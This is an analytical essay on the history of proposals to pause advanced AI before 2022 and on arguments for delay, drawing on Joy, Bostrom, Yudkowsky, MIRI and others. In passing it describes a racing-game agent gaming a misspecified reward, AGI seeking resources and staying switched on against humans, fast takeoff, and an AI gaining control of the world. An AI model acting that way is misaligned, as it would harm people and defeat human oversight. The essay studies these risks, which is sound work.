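# Arguments for and against a pause on advanced AI development before 2022

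## What would pausing AI have meant, and who could have asked for it?

A pause on advanced AI is a deliberate halt to building AI systems beyond some level of ability, either for a fixed time or until their makers meet a safety condition. The idea reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. By then a small group of people had been writing for some twenty years about the possibility that advanced AI would end humanity, but hardly any of them had campaigned for a pause. Wei Dai, who has long taken part in their discussions, has said that before 2022 nearly everyone in the field supported trying to build a safe machine instead.

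They worried first about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work, whereas a chess program matches them at only one. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) add in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that an AGI would handle kinds of problems that were new to it. The step beyond AGI is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

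Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and small failures are easy to produce. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions a program for a boat-racing game that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race, because its designers had specified the reward slightly wrong. The same sort of mistake in a superintelligence could be fatal. Gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a powerful machine that was merely indifferent to people might harm them while pursuing something else.

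Sotala and Yampolskiy write that making some AGIs safe is not enough, because somebody also has to ensure that nearly all the others are safe or cannot do much damage. They think people often forget this. Anyone who accepts the point needs a view on how to restrain other people's projects, and a pause is one candidate.

### Pausing, slowing down and giving up

The best-known example of a pause comes from biology. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that spliced genes between organisms. Most of the work resumed after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where the attendees agreed on safety rules.

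A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in speed that stops short of a halt. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues reported that the computing power available for AI had recently been doubling every three to four months, or growing eightfold to sixteenfold a year. An agreement to allow only one doubling a year would have been a severe slowdown, but it would not have required any laboratory to close.

Relinquishment means permanently giving up a technology because it is too dangerous, whereas a pause leaves open the possibility of resuming once safety research is done. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agreed to do the same.

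Differential technological development is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. In practice it has often meant funding alignment research and leaving the rest of AI alone. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, one participant says the community's explicit goal is to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities. People can pursue that goal without asking anyone to pause AI development.

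### The people who discussed the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky gave up that theory within a few years and turned the institute towards alignment. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky long expected that MIRI, or a very similar group, would have to build the first safe AGI, and the 2013 bylaws kept that possibility open. People with such a plan want more time, but a halt that applied to everyone would also stop their own work.

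Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider readership. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. When Everitt and colleagues compared the research agendas of the main groups in 2018, they found that only the Future of Life Institute's was broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI. They add that many of the other organisations evidently cared about those consequences but had written agendas about how to build AGI correctly.

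The rest of the group worked inside companies that were trying to build AGI. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and became part of Google in 2014. OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in 2015, initially as a nonprofit. Both employed safety researchers, who turned older, more philosophical worries into machine learning problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward or doing damage while it is still learning. If these researchers had called for a halt, they would have been asking their employers to stop trying to build AGI, which was the companies' reason for existing.

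Friendship may have had a similar effect outside the companies. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, lists reasons people gave for not urging slower progress. One is that AI builders were "good friends of the AI safety community" and their goodwill helped get safety taken seriously in the labs.

It is also hard to say whom any of these people should have petitioned. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist. Governments did have policies on AI in general, but much of that policy consisted of funding its development. European Union bodies and their industrial partners had committed over 3 billion euros to research in AI and robotics, and China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The scientific profession was no better prepared for such a petition. A panel of the Association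 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had considered the long-term dangers and was sceptical overall, though it thought more research would be valuable.

### What there was to pause

In 2010 computers could beat every human at chess, filter spam and produce rough translations, but they were poor at identifying what was in a photograph. By 2016 they were good at it, and in March of that year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues still judged every existing AI to be confined to a rather narrow domain, though they saw a trend towards generality in AlphaZero, which had mastered several board games with one method. By 2021 that trend had gone much further. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, wrote passable prose, translated, and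 answered questions on most subjects without separate training for each, and a model descended from it was completing lines of code for programmers. GPT-3 also made things up and lost track of long tasks. Most people had never used anything like it, as ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022.

Somebody who proposed a pause in 2010 would have had to name a threshold that no project was near. In surveys from the 2010s, researchers' median estimates for the arrival of AGI fell between 2040 and 2061, with individual answers ranging from a few years to never. By 2021, an advocate could have pointed to the largest language models and the handful of companies training them.

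In the LessWrong discussion where Wei Dai remarked on the field's unity, another participant asked what coordinating a pause would have looked like before there was any race to stop. The answer was mostly about preparation. The field could have said openly that alignment research might fail and that a halt might then be necessary. It could have discouraged plans for one group to build a world-changing AI without wide consent, approached prominent AI researchers sooner, and gathered money and people for a later effort. Campaigners might then have sought an early ban, or waited for an arms race to begin and opposed it.

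This reply seems fair but incomplete. None of that work needed a dangerous system to exist already, so the weakness of AI in 2010 cannot by itself explain why the work was missing. That weakness does help explain why there was nothing like the 2023 letter, which asked particular laboratories to stop a particular kind of training.

### Three assumptions

A commenter in the same discussion suggested instead that people did not consider a pause because they took three things for granted about how AGI would arrive and what would happen if they talked about it.

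The first was that compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system, would not be the bottleneck. Almost every current proposal for stopping AGI works by restricting compute, because large training runs need many specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. If AGI didn't require so many chips, an agreement would have to cover every capable programmer with a computer, which would make it far more intrusive and far less likely to work. Another participant compared the case to the drug trade, arguing that if building AGI were as easy as running a cartel, nobody could hope to prevent it, and the only option left would be to make sure that somebody good built it first.

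People had reason to think compute might be plentiful. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates of the human brain's capacity, 10^14 operations a second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10^17 from Bostrom. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10^16, and the five-hundredth fastest reached 10^13. The brain estimates and the supercomputer figures count different kinds of operation, and there is no reliable way to convert between them. Taken at face value, they imply that the best machine of 2012 had a hundred times the power of a brain on the lower estimate and a tenth of it on the higher. If hardware kept improving while software lagged, whoever found the right program would have enough cheap machines available to run thousands or millions of copies. Such a stock of machines is usually called a hardware overhang.

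The second assumption was about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the fast version as common in discussions a decade or two ago, especially Yudkowsky's. In this scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months by improving itself, using so little compute that it might be a "brain in a box in a basement".

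That story leaves no room for a pause of several years, because campaigners have nothing alarming to show a government before takeoff and no time to negotiate afterwards. The commenter argued that a pause looks plausible today partly because there are several years in which ordinary people can talk to an AI but no superintelligence exists, a period the story left out. As evidence, the commenter cited Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on why there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, in which, on the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky assumed that a machine able to hold an intelligent conversation would already be an AGI.

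Definitions of a fast or slow takeoff vary. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a takeoff "hard", meaning fast, if an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. They took the term from earlier work that had limited it to months or less, and extended it because even a few years might be too little time for society to react. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth: output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A takeoff could be slow by this definition and still leave governments very little time. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, lists Christiano's definition among several and thinks the whole concept is too unclear for how heavily people rely on it. A pause depends on a narrower condition than any of these definitions, which is that the time between the first AI that frightens enough people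 and the first AI that nobody can stop is long enough to reach an agreement.

The first two assumptions are also connected. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a hardware overhang as one route to a fast takeoff, because a new program can spread immediately across machines that already exist. A reader who thought compute was abundant around 2012 therefore had a reason to expect a fast takeoff, and anyone who later changed their mind about compute would have had less reason to expect one.

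The third assumption was that knowledge about AI could itself be dangerous. An infohazard is true information whose spread can cause harm, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious. An attention hazard is a narrower danger, where drawing notice to a possibility can do harm even without technical detail. The commenter pointed to MIRI, which announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly for fear that its results might help people build more capable AI. To someone with that fear, an international campaign for a pause could look like the worst option, because it would alert every government and ambitious company that a small and obscure field might lead to enormous power.

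The commenter found the first two reasons for not considering a pause compelling and the third "fuzzier." The list is a guess, made afterwards, about how other people had been thinking. The commenter supposed that all three reasons had mostly been background habits of thought that kept a pause from coming up. If so, few people would have written that they rejected a pause because compute was cheap or takeoff would be fast. Evidence for the guess has to come from what they wrote about compute, takeoff and publicity while arguing about something else.

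## Did anyone propose a pause before 2022?

Wei Dai's claim that the field was "almost fully united" for some twenty years rests partly on a search for exceptions. Apart from Wei Dai's own posts, the closest result was a 2013 essay by the researcher Brian Tomasik, who was lukewarm about a pause. Wei Dai did not fully trust the search because it is hard to know which words earlier writers would have used.

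More than one essay from before 2022 raised the idea of stopping AI development. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the idea of giving up thinking machines back to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" on machines. Butler was at least half joking, and much of what came later is also hard to treat as a serious proposal. A serious proposal needs something to stop, someone to stop it and an author who wants it stopped, and most of the texts from before 2022 lack at least one of these.

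### Joy and Kurzweil

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy (2000) called for relinquishing the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule). Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and had helped design its processors. Until about a year earlier, he had thought chips would stop improving around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that progress could continue for another thirty years, so that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that a robot able to copy itself would soon follow.

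Joy grouped the three technologies together because each might produce things that replicate. He also thought small groups would be able to misuse them. Building an atomic bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge. He considered two other ways to avoid the danger, settling space and building defensive shields, and rejected both. He thought shields powerful enough to work would be at least as dangerous as whatever they were meant to stop.

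He was vague about what had to stop. He wrote of limiting "the technologies that are too dangerous" and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but he didn't list any experiments or say how capable a machine would have to be to count as too dangerous.

Joy modeled enforcement on the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that followed, on biological and chemical arms. Inspectors would need a similar system on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they would allow inspections. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that this would be harder than nuclear arms control, because commercial and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, and inspection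 gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work.

Bill Joy called relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see, but his proposed next step was a larger discussion. He had raised the subject twice at Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. He kept working to make software more reliable, and said he would be morally obliged to stop if he ever came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous.

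Joy expected that nobody would need large facilities and that the breakthrough to self-replication could come without warning, and he concluded that the world should start giving up some technologies early. His essay therefore also counts against the view that cheap computing and a sudden breakthrough would keep people from thinking of a halt.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that October. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and noted that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he opposed stopping a broad field of research, which he said would mean telling cancer patients that research on their treatments was over. He also argued that it would be economic suicide for any company or country that did it alone. Nanotechnology, his main example, came out of a trend towards smaller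 components across all of industry, so nobody could shut it down as a single project. He thought a ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

Instead he supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular designs within a field. One example was the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline against building physical objects that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, so that any replicator would have to fetch them from a secure central server, which could deny the request. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, estimating that the damage from viruses was much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

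Kurzweil was a little unfair to Joy, who had asked for limits on certain technologies and never quite for the end of whole fields. Kurzweil himself said they differed only over how fine-grained the limits should be. But all the specific limits he proposed were for nanotechnology. He offered no design rule for AI comparable to the central server, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he came to doubt whether regulation and partial relinquishment would be enough for AGI. For the time being, he could suggest nothing better than fostering good values in society and hoping that the machines would reflect them. Neither side of the period's most famous exchange on giving up dangerous technology produced a worked-out proposal for AI.

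### Berglas, and a survey of the options

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, had a much more definite target. In an essay that he circulated in several drafts between 2009 and 2012, he argued that computers as powerful as a human brain were very near. He wanted governments to stop AGI research and also to outlaw the production of more powerful processors, make new ones weaker and destroy those that already existed. An inspector can count and seize processors, which nobody can do with an idea, and in that respect Berglas anticipated the proposals of the 2020s. (The essayist Gwern Branwen was writing at about the same time on how few factories make advanced chips.)

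Berglas, one of the few people who had plainly called for AI to be stopped, had given up the plan by the time the field's main survey of responses appeared. In a note to that survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he had told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or prevent AGI by any other means. They do not give his reasons.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is the best evidence that people had thought of a pause. It has separate headings for outlawing AGI, restricting hardware and regulating research, and Sotala was at MIRI when he wrote it. Under the first heading they list the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who suggested stopping AGI research in a book mostly about genetic engineering. His precedents included China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now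 has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. They also list Weng and colleagues, who considered a ban that would either be permanent or last until people found a way to reconcile human and robot values. The temporary ban would be a pause by the usual definition, though it was meant to protect a human-centred society and had little to do with extinction.

The regulators in the survey came closer to describing a working mechanism:

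- The American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review research in dangerous areas and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also thought that dedicated work on AGI could wait while people gathered more information.
- Yampolskiy himself had coauthored a proposal for boards modelled on the committees that vet medical experiments. They could respond to AGI research with anything from supervision to a complete ban, and would encourage work on safety.
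- Wilson proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other line of research. If they found that there was, member states would have to regulate the work or even prohibit it temporarily.

Wilson's plan has nearly everything a pause needs: a trigger, someone to judge when it has been met, someone to enforce the halt, and the possibility of resuming work. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI up to then. However, it was a general treaty on dangerous technologies, and it would have halted work only once the experts agreed that they were worried. Most academics at the time were not worried.

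Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation," though unsure what form would work best, and counted it among the most promising options for the medium term. They saw an AGI arms race as one of the worst things that could happen, and noted that governments had managed to regulate many technologies internationally. But they did not consider proposals for relinquishment viable. They argued that nobody had ever successfully relinquished a general, multi-use technology like AGI "for good," and saw no theoretical reason to expect that anyone would.

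The lack of a precedent for giving something up "for good" is a reasonable objection to a permanent ban, but supporters of a pause don't need such a precedent because a pause is temporary. The survey splits temporary bans between two categories, with Wilson under regulation and Weng and colleagues under relinquishment. It supports regulation and dismisses relinquishment, so it never weighs a temporary halt on its own merits. The discussion of relinquishment takes up about one page out of thirty-three, and later pages go into far more detail on how to confine an AGI or give it acceptable goals.

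### Goertzel's nanny and Tomasik's treaties

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, published the period's most explicit argument for delay. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) proposed building a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers to hold off the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of dramatically superhuman machines. The delay could last forever, or until people understood how to proceed safely. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, the system would prevent technological developments that might hinder it, reinterpret its goals if humans asked it to, and hand over control to another AI at a time fixed in advance.

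An AI nanny would impose a real delay and be a far stronger enforcer than any treaty body, but somebody would have to build it first. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, objected that making a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a safe AGI of any kind. That seems right, since a nanny with the wrong goals would already control the surveillance system.

 

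Goertzel (2011) put the idea forward tentatively in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, opening with the remark that the more he thought about it, the more he wondered whether an AI Nanny might be the best path. He was not asking laboratories to stop in the meantime. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt argued for developing AGI in the open instead of regulating it, and for investing in it early, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress slow.

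In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), the essay that Wei Dai's search found, Tomasik argued that states would probably build AGI first or take over whoever was about to, and that rival states would then cut corners on safety to win. He proposed better treaties and verification, stronger international institutions, research on what causes arms races, more trade and less nationalism. None of these would stop AI research. He mentioned a moratorium only once, saying that governments might be able to impose one on private developers after recognising the problem.

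Tomasik did see an advantage in acting early. Most AI research was public at the time, so he thought a country would lose little by delaying, and that governments that considered the matter decades ahead would be more likely to cooperate than panic. But he also cited the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who had found in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States wanted and could develop while the agreement lasted. Tomasik's best hope was some form of world government, but he didn't suggest waiting for it.

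He suspected that research like MIRI's had higher expected value than his own proposal, international cooperation, which he recommended mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. Wei Dai rightly called this unenthusiastic. It was also advice about where to donate, and a reader who followed it would have supported diplomacy in general.

### Asilomar and MIRI in 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers and company executives to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 with a pause already in force. The AI researchers had not paused anything, and the 23 statements they agreed on, which the institute published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), do not call for a halt. According to the preamble, AI's continued development will bring "amazing opportunities".

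A few of the principles do encourage restraint. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict control, and superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Taken literally, the last one would rule out a superintelligence built for the advantage of one company or state. But the signatories named no one to judge whether a project met that condition and set no penalty for failing to meet it. The document has since collected 5,720 signatures, probably partly because it is easy to sign.

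The drafting method made a stronger text, such as a call to stop work, unlikely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers surveyed participants on each version of each principle, and every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of them. A small minority could therefore keep a proposal out. Even a principle that merely advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI drew a complaint from Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list. He said it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he thought distracted from unemployment and terrorism.

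Another text from 2017, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), was not published until five years later. It described the standards an organisation would have to meet before anyone could trust it to build AGI, such as tight security, secrecy about results, trustworthy leadership and a heavy commitment to alignment. One participant in the LessWrong discussion reads this as the first expression of a pro-pause position at MIRI. That reading has some merit, because MIRI stated in 2017 that it did not believe any existing project met all its conditions, and a reader who also believed that a careless project could kill everyone might well conclude that all of them should stop.

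MIRI drew a different conclusion. Its strategy summary from the same year, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's document, describes a plan in which an adequate project gets ahead of the others and builds an aligned AGI with the fewest abilities needed for a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. Those tasks would be enough to end the period in which somebody else's AGI might destroy the world. Humanity would then have a stable period to decide, without hurry, what it wanted in the long run.

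So MIRI did want a long delay, but one that started after the first AGI existed. It expected technology built with that AGI to secure the delay, which is similar to Goertzel's AI nanny proposal. Neither plan required the builders of the first system to wait for anyone's permission.

 

MIRI did not release the document until May 2022, so it could not have started a campaign before then. Bensinger said that staff had wanted to publish it for years but never produced a rewrite they were happy with. When it came out, he still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing.

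The historian Michael Bess called more plainly for delay in his chapter *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020). He argued that humanity should not build human-level machines unless someone could show that they were reliably stable and obedient, and he would have welcomed an indefinite postponement until then. But he thought history gave little reason to count on this restraint, so he devoted the chapter to what to do if it failed.

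### The bans people did campaign for

During the same years, other people campaigned hard against particular uses of AI. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI researchers signed it, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. A coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had been lobbying for a treaty since 2013. The campaigners had a clear target and clear decision-makers to appeal to, and governments had begun to discuss the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva.

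Proposals to restrict facial recognition had more success. San Francisco barred city departments from using it in May 2019. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place. She also called for a ban on applications that could not comply with human rights law. So it was respectable for a senior international official to call for a moratorium on AI more than a year before ChatGPT was released. But her moratorium concerned uses such as surveillance, and would have let laboratories go on training more capable models.

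These campaigners could point to harm that was already happening or very close, so people could be alarmed without believing in superintelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who worked against autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that armies would at first field "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium, until 2050, on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared that conscious machines might suffer, possibly in enormous numbers. He proposed the ban even though no laboratory was known to be close to making such a machine and scientists did not agree on how to recognise consciousness in one. A writer worried about extinction could likewise have proposed a ban on AGI research, with a scope and an end date, at any point in the 2010s.

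Wei Dai's claim is therefore mostly right, but "almost fully united" is too strong for a field whose own survey, with an author at MIRI, backed regulation and described a treaty that could suspend research. People in the field also knew about proposals to ban AGI and hardware, and had reasons for rejecting them. But nobody in the field pushed for such a proposal. The people who asked most directly for restraint, such as Joy, McKibben and Bess, came from outside. Carl Shulman of MIRI wrote about arms control for AGI, but as an analyst. As late as September 2021, the person who raised humanity's failure to coordinate as the central problem in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* did so anonymously.

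Nobody has found evidence of a campaign to pause AGI development before 2022. A forgotten mailing-list post that explicitly asks for a pause may still turn up, but a campaign is much harder to overlook because it leaves behind letters, signatures, organisations and objections from the people it targets. The campaign against autonomous weapons left all of these.

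## What was the case for delay?

From 2003 onwards, several of the field's central figures, who might have campaigned for a pause, wrote down arguments that AI, or technology in general, should arrive later or more slowly.

### Delay is cheap next to extinction

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* with an apparent case against delay. He supposed that an advanced civilisation would one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10^10 people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than 10^13 potential lives. If people could live as simulations on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

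That seems to be an argument for the fastest possible progress, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion:

- Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation spread across them could last about as long.
- The delays that people can realistically cause last years or decades.
- A delay forfeits a sliver of that future, and an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, forfeits nearly all of it.
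- Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept almost any delay that makes such a catastrophe less likely.

If the civilisation lasted a billion years, or ten million centuries, with 10^23 lives in each century, it would contain 10^30 lives. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save an expected 10^28 lives, one per cent of the total. A ten-year delay would lose a tenth of a century's lives, or 10^22. The gain is a million times the loss, and the delay would have to last ten million years before the two were equal. Bostrom values a one-point reduction at a delay of "over 10 million years".

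The number of stars cancels out of this comparison, so only the length of the future matters. If later disasters cut the expected future to 100,000 years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a thousand years of delay, far longer than most advocates of a pause want.

Bostrom's moral assumptions matter more. He counts it as a loss if a happy person who might have existed never does, and he gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today, although he says the argument survives some discounting. He also assumes that the civilisation would be just as good if it started later. A reader who rejects the first assumption has no reason to care about most of the 10^30 lives.

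People who accept all of this still have a reason to limit the delay, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared that danger with the danger from AI. On his model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by more than the yearly risk from everything else. If that outside risk were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should stop waiting once another year of research would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

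Bostrom's calculation also does not show whether delaying AI would reduce the risk at all. If a pause raised the risk by one percentage point, the same calculation would count just as heavily against it. In 2003 he advised minimising existential risk by whatever means worked.

### Counting only the people now alive

*Astronomical Waste* also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which morality is mainly about people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it would take an average of about 40 years from each living person. Bostrom thought that was a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But he also thought there was at least a one per cent chance that technology would arrive in time to give some living people enormously long lives. Those people have to survive until it arrives, so someone with this view should care about speed as well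 as safety. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, repeats the point. Kurzweil made a similar appeal when he objected that Joy's limits would let down cancer patients.

Bostrom (2026) quantifies this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He gives the average living person another 40 years without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. Launching immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

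This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Most of the paper is about how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year makes the launch two percentage points safer. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived a launch today. The gain and the loss are therefore about equal. On these assumptions, waiting is better than launching now if the risk is much above 20 per cent, and worse if it is much below.

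Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let λ be the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + λ), which is about 19 per cent in this example. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk from research | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
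|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these answers are sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year. If people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch immediately again.

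In a more elaborate version of the model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, by 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully.

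The lengths of these pauses depend a lot on his guesses about research. The most common are 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, exactly when he assumes that progress on safety slows down. He doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence, but he does work out what would follow if it did. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80 per cent, a sharp fall in death rates before the launch lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18.

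The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This fairly describes Bostrom's advice for the years before AGI, but it leaves out the pause afterwards. Bostrom says that the paper does not support any particular policy by itself. He left the interests of future generations for later work, so he has not taken back his 2003 argument.

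The model is also more favourable to a pause than its headline number suggests. If the initial risk is 95 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is 15.5 years. The people who were most afraid of AI before 2022 could therefore have supported a long delay for the sake of people already alive, provided they expected the extra years of research to reduce the risk.

### Research that has to happen in order

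Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, gave a reason to expect that they would. FAI stands for friendly AI, his name for a superintelligence that shares human values. His argument goes roughly like this:

- The future depends mainly on whether somebody works out how to build a friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
- Friendly AI requires a series of insights that build on one another, so adding researchers shortens the work only a little.
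- People can cobble an unfriendly AI together from many separate pieces, and raw computing power probably helps them more.
- Economic growth supplies more researchers and more computers, which speeds up the unfriendly kind more than the friendly kind.
- Slower growth is therefore good news.

Suppose, for illustration, that friendly AI takes thirty one-year steps that must be done in sequence, however many people work on it, while unfriendly AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work that can be done in any order. With 25 people building unfriendly AI, it arrives after 40 years, ten years after friendly AI. If a richer world employs 50, unfriendly AI arrives after 20 years, when friendly AI is two-thirds finished.

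Yudkowsky said he would prefer the deadline to fall in 2055 rather than 2035. He had been thinking of publishing a collection of ideas for raising economic growth, including a national network of robotic electric cars, but he hesitated because any that worked might bring the deadline closer.

One commenter thought the argument relied on so many separate claims that the probability of all of them being true was below one per cent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look impossible, even a moon landing, by breaking it into enough supposedly necessary steps. Other commenters doubted that growth would favour unfriendly AI, since chip research may have to proceed in sequence and already had all the money it could use, whereas friendly AI research had so little that extra wealth might help it more. Another commenter pointed out that basic research is a tiny part of the world economy,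 so other forces could easily outweigh the effect of growth. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth and speed up military technology.

Most of these objections are to slowing economic growth, and they are much weaker against a pause on AI itself. A recession slows everyone down, but a pause would stop work on unfriendly AI and let work on friendly AI continue. In the made-up case with 50 people, a ten-year pause would give friendly AI the ten extra years it needed. Yudkowsky's reasoning supports such a pause better than it supports slow growth, but he did not mention a pause in the post.

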